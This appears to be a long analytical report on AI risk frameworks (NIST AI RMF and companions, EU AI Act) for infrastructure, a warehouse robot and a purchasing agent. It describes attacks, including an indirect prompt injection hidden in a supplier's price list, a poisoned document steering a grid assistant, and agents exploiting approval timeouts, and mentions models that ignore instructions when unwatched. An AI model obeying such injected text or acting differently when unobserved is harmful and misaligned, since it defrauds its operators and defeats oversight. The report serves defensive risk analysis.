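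Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to specify which fallback states remain safe under degraded conditions. They also recommend that staff practise running the system in a degraded mode, since a manual fallback is of little use if nobody has operated the pumps by hand for years.

The engineering argument is sound, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners, standards and policy documents describe many of these operating constraints more clearly than reproducible experiments do. They use these sources as evidence of the constraints, not as proof that a particular safeguard works.

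### Failures that spread

Suppose ten water companies each use a different forecasting model, and each model fails on 1% of days, independently of the others. The chance that all ten models fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. If all ten companies instead use the same model, and each failure affects every company at once, all ten lose their forecasts on 1% of days.

Failures average one every ten days across the group in both cases, but the consequences differ because a company whose pumps fail may need to borrow water or staff from a neighbour. A company that estimates only its own risk gets the same answer in both cases.

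A failure can also spread from one kind of system to another. Thapa and colleagues describe an AI assistant that helps the operator of an electricity grid. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults, which leads the assistant to recommend an unsafe switching action. The operator is short of time and accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The action strains neighbouring systems, while other software reuses the false information and delays the recovery. Protective AI systems can also reinforce a disturbance if they react to one another.

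Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) write in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can usually handle uncertainty that resembles their training data but struggle with crises that go beyond it. A cascading failure is hard for a model to handle because many unusual things happen at once. For embodied AI in infrastructure, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend bounded autonomy combined with human and institutional oversight.

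There is little evidence on cascades. The CSIRO team screened 250 sources, kept 226 and sorted each under one or more of five aspects of risk.

| Aspect of risk | What it covers | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways to compromise data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Cross-system propagation | The spread of failures between systems | 23 |
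| Control authority | Whether people, AI or attackers control the outcome | 40 |
| Response capacity | An organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from failures | 35 |

Only about a tenth of the sources deal with how failures spread, which means that researchers know much less about this than about how AI helps attackers. Because the counts measure published work and not incidents, they don't show that cascading failures are rare or unimportant. The review also covers only large general-purpose models and systems built on them, so its findings may not apply to a small program that only forecasts water demand.

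Thapa and colleagues found that existing frameworks contain useful principles but give infrastructure operators limited guidance on old equipment, continuous operation, supplier-controlled models, and safety-critical timing. For example, a framework may recommend monitoring and human oversight without explaining how to isolate a faulty model or reverse an update while the plant keeps running. Frameworks also differ in their terms and the evidence they call for, which can leave it unclear who should approve an update or report an incident.

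Defenders of a general framework would put such procedures in a companion document. The confusion over responsibility is harder to resolve that way, because another document could add to it.

### Adoption and safeguards

The criticism is more urgent if operators are giving AI control of equipment faster than they can make it safe. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that this is happening in the United States. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace released on 3 December 2026, draws on a year of research into AI and critical infrastructure. They say AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks, but that "few guardrails have emerged".

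They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyber threats they are still struggling to control. They also expect AI to replace some workers, which would leave fewer people able to intervene or reverse a decision. AI in turn depends on utilities, because data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A power failure could therefore disable an AI system that the electricity company needs to restore power.

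Pendleton and colleagues recommend applying established technology resilience practices to AI in infrastructure now, before changes become too expensive or impractical. They direct this advice to governments, businesses and other organisations because no single group controls all the systems involved.

To show what is at stake, critics of the frameworks contrast a bank's AI model, whose failure might trigger an unnecessary fraud alert, with a control system whose failure might cut off power or water. The comparison is somewhat unfair to their opponents, because the use of a system matters more than the industry. A failure that stopped all of a bank's payments would be much worse than a false alert, and an AI system at a utility may only sort invoices.

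OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes infrastructure operators using AI for dashboards, real-time load balancing and, more recently, decision support from several AI agents. A figure for "AI adoption" that counts these uses together is a poor measure of physical risk, because a dashboard leaves the decision to a person while a system that balances loads may act by itself. It would be more useful to know how many operators let AI control equipment, and what share of those have tested a fallback.

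Lee (2026) also warns, in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are improving security monitoring of their operational systems. Lee is chief executive of Dragos, which sells security for such systems and would benefit if operators agreed.

In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, called more broadly for the resilience of physical operations to become a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration. Much of the coalition's concern is about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses in industrial equipment. They could attack a waterworks that uses no AI, so this concern is a stronger argument for better OT security than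 for changing the AI RMF.

### How far the AI RMF answers the critics

NIST's framework does address physical harm. Its definition of safety covers life, property and the environment, and under MEASURE 2.6, systems should fail safely. Its examples of harm also include damage to supply chains and other interrelated systems.

This is a good answer to the claim that the AI RMF is only about data and decisions, but it is less convincing on the specific ways physical action changes risk. The warehouse team could record the robot's braking time as its response time under MEASURE 2.6 and never measure how long a supervisor needs to intervene. A waterworks could show that its AI system switches off reliably without showing that the pumps are safe once it is off. Ten companies could each apply every subcategory to their own system and not discover that they all depend on the same model. The Berkeley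 profile for general-purpose AI does, however, tell developers to look for errors that could occur in many places at once.

NIST could close part of this gap without writing rules for robots or pumps. To make organisations consider what happens after the AI stops, it could add an outcome such as "the organisation has identified and tested a safe fallback for each operating condition, and knows how long people have to intervene". A bank could meet it by sending loan applications to human staff when its model fails, and a waterworks by switching its pumps to fixed rules.

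The details could then go into a companion, such as the critical infrastructure profile that NIST has proposed. Existing regulation may also supply some of them. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), which calls for a federal framework for data centre security, notes that many safety-critical AI systems already face stricter security standards under state and sector-specific rules. Such rules would help the distributor most if they covered the learned person detector as well as the motors and brakes.

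## The case that binding requirements are what is missing

Even with more guidance, in the core or in companion documents, the car-parts distributor would not know how many collisions are too many, and a company could still ignore the guidance. Some critics conclude that the frameworks' main weakness is a lack of legal force. They want an authority that sets the acceptable level of risk and decides whether a system may operate.

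In the warehouse example, the team added a scanner because the robot would otherwise hit someone every 11 years, more often than the team's own limit allowed. A rival that set its limit at one collision every ten years could run the same robot without a scanner, save the money, and still follow the AI RMF. Its staff would bear the extra risk, and the framework gives them no power to refuse it.

### Affirmative safety

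*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers of the most advanced AI. A regulator would set a limit for each type of risk, and developers would have to show that their work stays below it.

They take the idea from older industries. The designer of a US nuclear reactor has to show that core damage is likely to occur less than once in 10,000 years. The US also aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. Comparing a new danger with familiar ones gives a reason for choosing a particular number, and the warehouse team never had such a reason.

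Wasil and colleagues also cite a scale from the International Electrotechnical Commission for failures in electronic safety systems. A failure is "frequent" if its chance of occurring each year is above one in 1,000, and "incredible" if that chance is below one in ten million. Even with the scanner, the robot's rate of one collision in 110 years counts as "frequent".

Their example limits for advanced AI include:

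- one in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, and the same for AI systems that escape human control;
- one in 10,000 for a widespread, significant increase in discrimination;
- one in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

These numbers are illustrative and have no stated time period. If a limit of one in 100,000 applied to each developer every year, ten developers could together create a risk of about one in 1,000 over ten years. A regulator would have to set the time period before it could enforce the limit.

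A developer could offer evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training to show that it meets a limit. In one proposed test, the developer receives 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. An unknown number have learned to ignore instructions when they infer that the evaluator is not paying attention, and the developer has to find them by examining the models' internal workings. The regulator could also consider the company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

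Wasil and colleagues credit the AI RMF with introducing a common language for risk, and they strongly agree with its advice to stop development when risks are unacceptable. They object that companies can ignore this advice and that NIST does not define what level of risk is acceptable. Their proposal covers only advanced, high-risk AI, so it would not apply to the warehouse robot.

### A licence for each deployment

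*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring official permission for each use of a high-risk system. It argues that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a power grid.

On a power grid, one operator's choice of risk tolerance affects its neighbours. If an operator rejects an AI system as too risky but a neighbour installs it, a blackout that starts in the neighbour's network could spread to the operator that rejected it.

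Saparning compares AI with aviation, where an aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness before it can fly. The paper goes too far in claiming that aviation regulators do not ask airlines to map risk, since US airlines must also run safety management systems that identify and assess hazards. The aviation example therefore supports requiring a licence in addition to risk management, not instead of it.

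Under the proposal, each deployment gets five scores from 0 to 100, for risk (*R*), alignment with human goals and rules (*A*), effects on third parties (*E*), human control (*C*) and auditability (*T*). The basic rule is to approve the deployment if

min(*R*, *A*, *E*, *C*, *T*) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the threshold for that country and use. Each score can have its own threshold. If all five thresholds are 70 and a grid system scores 90, 85, 80, 88 and 60, the regulator denies permission because of the 60, although the average is above 80. For critical infrastructure, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also pass. A control score of 75 with an interval from 65 to 85 would therefore fail.

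The formula is flawed because Saparning defines *R* as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a more dangerous system would score higher and pass more easily. The scales for *R* and *E* both have to run backwards, with 100 as the safest score for *R*.

An approved system receives a digitally signed certificate with an expiry date, which insurers and infrastructure operators can check. The regulator can attach conditions, such as a human veto, and can revoke the certificate after a serious incident or if the model's behaviour drifts. A cryptographic fingerprint of the evidence shows whether anyone has altered it since the decision, but not whether it was sound. The robot supplier's figure of one miss in 100,000 could stay in the file unaltered and still be wrong for this warehouse. Saparning also leaves the thresholds to each jurisdiction, so a regulator would still have to answer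 the question the warehouse team found hardest.

Some governments already make decisions of this kind for particular systems. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) note in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration treats some medical AI software as a medical device, so it must undergo a risk analysis before sale. In Canada, every federal project that automates a decision about people must complete a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on safeguards. The answers place the project on one of four levels. The lowest requires basic documentation, while the highest, for decisions such as parole, requires outside review, a live human override and yearly recertification. The Treasury Board, which oversees government administration, can suspend projects that skip the assessment.

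### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main binding law to compare with the AI RMF. It bans some uses of AI and applies most of its detailed requirements to "high-risk" systems. Dhiman explains that a system's category depends mainly on whether its intended purpose is on a list, rather than on the measured probability and severity of harm. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

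Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to manage risk throughout the system's life. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, an online copy of the text as amended to July 2026, the provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
2. estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse;
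3. take account of data gathered after the system goes on sale;
4. adopt measures against the risks it has identified.

The provider must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add safeguards against those that remain, and give users the information they need. It must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. The warehouse team chose to set its limit in advance, but Article 9 would require a provider to do so.

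Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Article 15* sets out a duty to make high-risk systems resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, safeguards must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" several kinds of attack:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which means tampering with ready-made components used in training;
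- adversarial examples, also called model evasion;
- attacks on confidentiality;
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

This is much stronger than MEASURE 2.7, which only requires an organisation to evaluate and document security. If Article 15 applied to the warehouse robot, its provider would have to act on the finding that a patterned vest works in 30 of 100 approaches, not just record it. The provider would also have to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, so buyers would not depend on the supplier's goodwill for that figure.

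But neither article contains a numerical limit. Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", and Article 15 calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal challenges in implementing Article 15.

A draft European standard on risk management also "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a project page from the German standards body. The draft instead requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. A European provider would therefore choose its own limit, much like a user of the AI RMF, but it would have a legal duty to choose one, test against it and keep a record that the authorities could inspect.

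In most cases, no outside body would approve the system first. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an independent assessment, and providers of other systems assess their own. Saparning therefore also criticises the EU Act for relying on occasional document checks and producing no clear statement that a given hospital may use a given system for a given task.

The high-risk category also has gaps. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarifies that AI fulfils a "safety function" only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended only to improve performance or automate work do not qualify. A model sold to waterworks only to save electricity might not meet this definition, even though a mistake could make a tank overflow.

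### What applies in December 2026

Articles 9 and 15 do not bind anyone yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed that date by 16 months and the date for AI in regulated products by a year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
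| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and rules on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
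| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

The Omnibus also moved machinery, including robots like the one in the warehouse, to a separate route through the EU's Machinery Regulation.

If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hiring program that went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without meeting them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

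Enforcement has begun for other parts of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. For the AI systems it supervises, the Commission's AI Office can also impose a penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover for each day the company fails to obey an order.

Late technical standards were a major reason for the postponement. A company that follows a *harmonised standard*, a European standard that the European Commission has recognised for this purpose, can presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to finish the AI standards by August 2025 but missed the deadline. The Commission calls such standards voluntary "but decisive for legal certainty", because they help companies understand what to do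 and authorities know what to check.

By early December 2026, progress was uneven:

- **Quality management.** The Commission announced on 19 October that it had listed EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard for managing the quality of high-risk AI systems.
- **Risk management.** The standard meant to support Article 9 was still a draft. DIN took public comments on it until 11 November.
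- **Cybersecurity.** The standard for Article 15 was a draft too. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it repeats the article's list of attacks and adds objective criteria for deciding whether a safeguard achieves its goal. The warehouse team could have used such criteria to judge its red-team results.

The development of the standards has also drawn criticism for secrecy, and in late November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make it more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters because the standards will determine much of what words like "appropriate" mean in practice, and committees write them without a vote by elected politicians.

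### Legal force in the United States

A law can give a voluntary framework some force without making it compulsory. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state replaced in 2026, did this through an *affirmative defence*, a legal argument that can protect a company from liability if the company proves certain facts. According to Dhiman, a company could base the defence on ISO/IEC 42001 as well as on the AI RMF. Government buyers also increasingly treat the AI RMF as a baseline, so a supplier may need to follow it to win contracts.

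A defence of this kind gives companies a reason to adopt the framework while leaving them free to manage risk in another way. But the defence would be as vague as the framework. If an afternoon of red-teaming and a week of it both satisfy MEASURE 2.7, a company that spent only the afternoon could claim the same protection as one that spent the week. Adoption of the AI RMF would also be harder to prove than compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, because a company could show a court its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but would have to assemble its own evidence for the AI RMF.

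Governments can also withdraw such support quickly. Irigoyen and colleagues describe a 2024 memorandum in which the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess certain AI systems, in line with the AI RMF, before using them. The office replaced it in 2025. A 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework lasted until January 2025.

### Does adoption reduce harm?

Supporters of voluntary frameworks and supporters of binding rules both have little evidence that their approach changes what companies do. Irigoyen and colleagues reviewed methods for assessing AI risk and found that they are often theoretical or limited to one field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisation. The Guelph audit counted problems in the text of three frameworks but did not count injuries or security breaches at companies that used them.

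A survey of adoption would not show whether frameworks reduce accidents. Careful companies are probably more likely to adopt a framework, so they might have fewer accidents even if the framework had no effect. Comparing accident rates also takes very large samples. Suppose robots injure four people a year per 1,000 robots at companies without a framework, and two at similar companies with one. Researchers would have to follow nearly 12,000 robots in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Near misses are more common than injuries, so counting them would allow a smaller study, provided that both groups recorded them the same way.

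Supporters of binding rules cannot yet cite results under Articles 9 and 15 either. The staggered dates may eventually provide evidence, because researchers could compare systems subject to the duties from December 2027 with similar ones that are exempt or have longer to comply.

### Can anyone verify a fixed limit?

A limit is little use if nobody can tell whether a system meets it. The warehouse team's robot had a single, narrow task, and the team still needed 300,000 encounters without a miss to confirm a rate of no more than one miss in 100,000. A regulator that set the same limit for AI-enabled biological weapons could not run any such trial.

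Reactor designers can estimate a core damage rate of once in 10,000 years by estimating how often each pump, valve and power supply fails, then combining the figures, much as the warehouse team combined the camera model's misses with the scanner's. This works if they know the failure rates and understand which failures can occur together. Nobody has a comparable list of parts with known failure rates for a large AI model. Attackers make the estimate even harder because they look for the cases that the tests missed.

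Wasil and colleagues concede much of this. In 2024 they wrote that AI systems were highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks and that there were few formal guarantees of safety for the most advanced models. They also knew of no case in which research on models' inner workings had meaningfully strengthened an argument for safety. But they see poor understanding of a system as itself a source of risk. They would rather a developer did not proceed with a dangerous model if it cannot show that the model is safe enough.

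That is a reasonable position on catastrophic risks, but it could do harm if regulators applied it to every machine. The forklift that the robot replaces has hit one person in eight years. If a regulator refused the robot for lack of proof, the distributor would keep the forklift, which may be more dangerous.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach to acceptable risk "unworkable" and recommended tests of reasonableness, including a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose the robot's scanner costs $5,000, lasts ten years and cuts collisions from one every 11 years to one every 110. It prevents about 0.8 collisions over its life, at roughly $6,000 each. A second, independent scanner at the same price that caught nine in ten of the remaining cases would prevent about 0.08 collisions, at roughly $60,000 each. Under a reasonableness test, the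 team could buy only the first scanner, whereas a rule that demanded every technically feasible reduction in risk might require both.

A regulator could also require things it can verify. It could check whether a company set its limit before testing, whether outsiders attacked the system for at least a week, and whether the robot stopped in all 60 trials with its camera unplugged. Such rules would not prove that the overall risk is below one in 100,000, but they would prevent the rival company from skipping the work.

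### Is law too slow?

Defenders of voluntary frameworks also argue that a statute takes too long to amend. Article 15 names several kinds of attack but not prompt injection, though its wording about inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" is probably broad enough to cover it. Such broad wording goes out of date more slowly than a numerical limit or a detailed test would.

However, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the EU adopted it less than eight months later. Besides postponing the high-risk duties, the Omnibus added the bans on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material, in response to newly widespread uses of AI. NIST can revise its voluntary framework without a vote in a legislature, but it took almost four years to draft a successor to version 1.0.

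The EU puts general duties in the statute and leaves the details to standards, which experts can revise without a new law. This resembles the division between NIST's core and its companion documents, and it has the same weakness: when the standards were late, the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

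## Do the companion documents cover attacks?

NIST divides its guidance between a core framework and companion documents. This division works against attackers only if a security manager can start from the broad outcome in MEASURE 2.7, find the attacks that matter, and choose safeguards that someone can implement and check.

NIST has four main companions that deal with attacks on AI.

| Companion | What it contains | Status in December 2026 |
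|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile | Suggested actions under the AI RMF's own subcategories | Final since July 2024 |
| Adversarial machine learning taxonomy | A classified list of attacks and defences | Final since March 2025, with a draft successor open for comment until 18 December |
| Cyber AI Profile | Advice on AI for the outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework | Preliminary draft of December 2025 |
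| Control overlays | Safeguards from NIST's security catalogue, adapted to AI | Outline of one overlay, from January 2026 |

The car-parts distributor can apply the companion documents to two systems. One is the warehouse robot, whose camera model often misses a person in a patterned vest. The other is a new purchasing agent built on a language model. It reads suppliers' e-mails, checks the stock and places orders of up to $10,000 each without asking anyone. An attacker e-mails it a price list with a hidden instruction to order brake pads from a company that will never deliver them. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in material that the system reads. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker prompts the system themselves.

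### The Generative AI Profile

NIST's profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, describes 12 risks, including information security. The profile also explains direct and indirect prompt injection, attacks that the framework's core does not cover.

Under MEASURE 2.7, the profile suggests red-team tests against prompt injection, data poisoning, model extraction, membership inference and sponge examples. It also suggests checking that *fine-tuning* (further training for a particular task) has not weakened a model's safeguards. This is an improvement for the purchasing agent, because a manager who has never heard of prompt injection learns that the company needs to test for it.

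The profile is less helpful for the test itself because it has no pass mark. Suppose the testers send the agent 200 hostile e-mails and it obeys six of them, or 3%. The company still has to decide whether 3% is acceptable. An attacker can send 100 e-mails at almost no cost, and if each has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 95%.

Some other actions under MEASURE 2.7 concern watermarks, digital signatures and users' opinions about whether content is authentic. These actions may help against forged pictures but would not stop an instruction hidden in a price list.

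The profile is also of little use for the robot, because the camera model classifies pictures and does not generate anything. A new core could make the profile outdated, although the graphic NIST published with the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 still shows the same four functions.

### The taxonomy of attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides the list of attacks that the warehouse team was missing. It classifies attacks in much the same way as the draft successor and separates generative AI from *predictive* AI, which classifies things or makes forecasts.

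An index numbers 23 attacks: the list for predictive AI has 15, and the list for generative AI adds eight more. The patterned vest is an evasion attack (NISTAML.022). The instruction hidden in the price list is an indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015). The index places this attack under three possible attacker goals, which here would be to stop the purchasing agent from working, make it do the wrong thing, or make it reveal private data.

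The numbers are useful in contracts. The distributor could require a supplier to test for NISTAML.015, and that requirement would be much harder to evade than one for "appropriate security testing". In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev also predicted that the index would help companies build products that check compliance.

The taxonomy pairs attacks with defences and, as the OECD notes in its catalogue of AI policies, assesses the limits of those defences. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendations on risk tolerance because they think it depends too much on the application. They also describe the terminology as a starting point, not a complete list, and concentrate on attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data. An attack with a bright torch exploits the camera's lens instead, so a team that tested only the 23 numbered attacks might overlook it.

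The 2025 edition has little on agents. Its section on their security fills less than one page of a roughly 60-page main text. A company that bought an agent in April 2025 had to wait 19 months for NIST's draft successor, which focuses on agents.

### The Cyber AI Profile

In 2022 Neelou wanted NIST to give AI a security lifecycle based on the Cybersecurity Framework. The Cyber AI Profile comes close to this. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, organise their advice under the framework's functions, which now also include Govern. They divide the advice into three focus areas:

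- **Secure:** protecting an organisation's AI systems;
- **Defend:** using AI to improve cybersecurity;
- **Thwart:** resisting attackers who use AI.

Only Secure is mainly about attacks on AI systems. It also extends to physical processes. Covington's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives power grids that use AI to balance loads as one of the draft's examples.

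NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a working session that April, deals with two of the main complaints.

One is about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever the drafting team found nothing special to say about AI. Some commenters thought the phrase could hide real differences, and mentioned prompt attacks and the theft of model weights. NIST replies that some practices stay the same. Encrypting model weights, for instance, is no different from encrypting other stored data. That is true, but encryption does not help with the price list, which an encrypted connection would deliver to the agent intact.

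NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This is clearer, but a reader still can't tell whether a familiar safeguard is enough or whether nobody has found a better one yet. Commenters also suggested agreeing on minimum standards, such as for the privileges of agents and the tests a system must pass before it returns to service. Such standards would help the distributor much more than the new wording.

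Commenters' other complaint was that the draft's ratings of each outcome's importance, from 1 to 3, were unclear. NIST would now prefer to remove the ratings, arguing that priorities differ between a hospital and a shop, go out of date quickly, and may conflict with those in other profiles.

These arguments are reasonable, but they are also the arguments for keeping the AI RMF general. The Cybersecurity Framework has 106 outcomes. If the distributor's only security employee spent a week on each, the work would take about two years, and the profile would no longer show where to begin. NIST says priorities work well in profiles for a single sector, so the distributor may also need a companion document for its sector to help it use this one.

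NIST held another session in May on agents and other technical topics. But *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" in mid-November. The December 2025 document was only a preliminary draft, and NIST plans an initial public draft before the final version.

### The control overlays

The overlays may be the most useful companion for someone who has to secure a system. An *overlay* selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general security catalogue, for one kind of system and explains how to adapt them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes overlays for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

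So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) works through 11 controls and names 48 more that it may include. Each worked control has advice on AI and the numbers of the relevant attacks in the taxonomy. Several would have helped the warehouse team:

- **Threat modelling, SA-11(02).** Developers keep their understanding of the threats up to date from development to deployment. Neelou wanted a similar step in the AI RMF.
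- **Quality metrics, SA-15(01).** An organisation does not deploy a model that fails to meet the metrics it has set. This goes further than MEASURE 2.7, although the organisation still chooses the metrics.
- **Vulnerability scanning, RA-05.** An organisation scans the system at deployment, after any significant change to the model, and at regular intervals. The team would know that a new version of the camera model calls for another scan, but not how many of its own tests to repeat.

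The outline is weaker on defences. Four of the worked controls refer to evasion by its number. They cover threat modelling, quality metrics, the effects of changes, and learning from earlier deployments, but none explains how to make a camera model harder to fool.

The links to the taxonomy are also incomplete. The 11 controls refer to ten of the 15 attacks on predictive AI. The five missing attacks include backdoor poisoning, the attack with the blue dots on cracked parts. The control against denial of service refers to model extraction rather than the energy-latency attack, which overloads a model and seems a closer match. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so later drafts may fix this.

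A larger obstacle for the distributor is that NIST assumes users already have a cybersecurity programme and the hundreds of standard controls for a "moderate impact" system. A small company may have neither. The assumption also fits dangerous machines poorly, because a system whose failure could kill someone is "high impact" under NIST's categories for federal systems. NIST intends to reconsider this assumption.

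NIST planned to release drafts of the overview and the predictive overlay between April and June 2026. The project's page, last updated on 20 October, listed neither draft. The volume on agents is planned last, and NIST aims to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

### Catalogues from outside government

Two non-government catalogues fill some of the gaps. MITRE ATLAS is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of the methods used in ordinary computer attacks. It groups attackers' techniques by purpose and includes case studies, so a red team can use it to plan a whole attack. OWASP writes shorter lists for software developers. Its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models puts prompt injection first, and its advice includes restricting what the model can access and requiring human approval for high-risk actions. OWASP published a separate list for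 agents in December 2025. Both organisations can add threats without waiting for a government comment period. But the catalogues do not set a pass mark either, and a developer who follows OWASP's advice may not have the records that an auditor of SP 800-53 controls would expect.

### From a general outcome to a control

With NIST's documents alone, the distributor can get most of the way from the AI RMF to a safeguard for its purchasing agent:

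1. **Outcome.** Under MEASURE 2.7 of the AI RMF, the company evaluates and documents the agent's security.
2. **Test.** From the Generative AI Profile, it learns to include prompt injection in its red-team exercise.
3. **Attack.** In the taxonomy, it finds indirect prompt injection as NISTAML.015, with a discussion of possible defences.
4. **Control.** It looks for an overlay that links NISTAML.015 to specific controls, and there isn't one yet.

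None of the 11 worked controls in the predictive overlay mentions either kind of prompt injection, which is understandable because the taxonomy lists both only under generative AI. But the overlays for generative AI and agents do not exist, even in outline.

The closest match in wording is SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST advises checking input for system commands, much as companies check for *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types database commands into a website form. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but the purchasing agent receives both as ordinary text. "Please order 400 sets of brake pads" is a normal request if it comes in an e-mail from the sales department, but an attack if it appears in a supplier's price list. A filter that only looked for commands would block it in both cases.

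A better choice is AC-06, *least privilege*, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. NIST's draft advice explicitly includes AI agents. The distributor could limit its agent to existing suppliers and $2,000 of orders a day, and require a manager to approve any larger purchase. Otherwise, 20 false orders in one night could cost $200,000. The limits would block any order to an unknown company, however the attacker words the instruction. An attacker who breaks into an existing supplier's e-mail account could still cause up to $2,000 of unwanted orders a day.

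Least privilege is decades old, which supports NIST's view that many standard practices still apply. It is already in the SP 800-53 catalogue, so the distributor could use it today. But in the outline, NIST connects least privilege (AC-06) to model and data poisoning, not to prompt injection. An experienced security specialist would probably make the connection anyway, or look for it in OWASP's advice or MITRE's SAFE-AI. The distributor's purchasing manager, who has no reason to know about any of these, would probably stop at the third step.

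### Threats to groups of agents

The gaps may be wider where several agents work together. If one agent summarises e-mails and another places the orders, the second may trust a summary that contains the attacker's instruction. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists 193 threats to such systems in nine categories and scores 16 frameworks against them on a three-point scale.

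Many of the threats involve the people who supervise the agents. In one, a system carries out a request if nobody responds within two hours, so an attacker submits one on a Friday evening. In another, several agents produce so many requests that a tired manager approves all of them without reading them.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage of the 16 frameworks, at 65.3%. The headline results don't include a separate figure for NIST, but any NIST document among the 16 must have scored lower. The weakest category across all the frameworks was non-determinism (the same agents may act differently when given the same task twice), with an average score of 1.231.

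The 65.3% probably overstates OWASP's coverage. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any category, which seems to contradict that figure. The two results are consistent if scores run from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. A framework that covered nothing would then get 33%, and OWASP's average would be 1.96, just below the 2 that the researchers treat as the minimum to expect. If no coverage counted as 0% and full coverage as 100%, OWASP would get about 48%.

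The study is not a fair test of how much NIST already covers, and its results are more useful as a guide to what NIST could add. Nguyen and colleagues used generative AI to produce about 1,700 candidate threats, and they instructed it to explain how each differed from the risks already in NIST's publications. If the threats that NIST covers are left out, its documents will naturally score badly on the rest. In addition, only one certified professional did the initial expert review.

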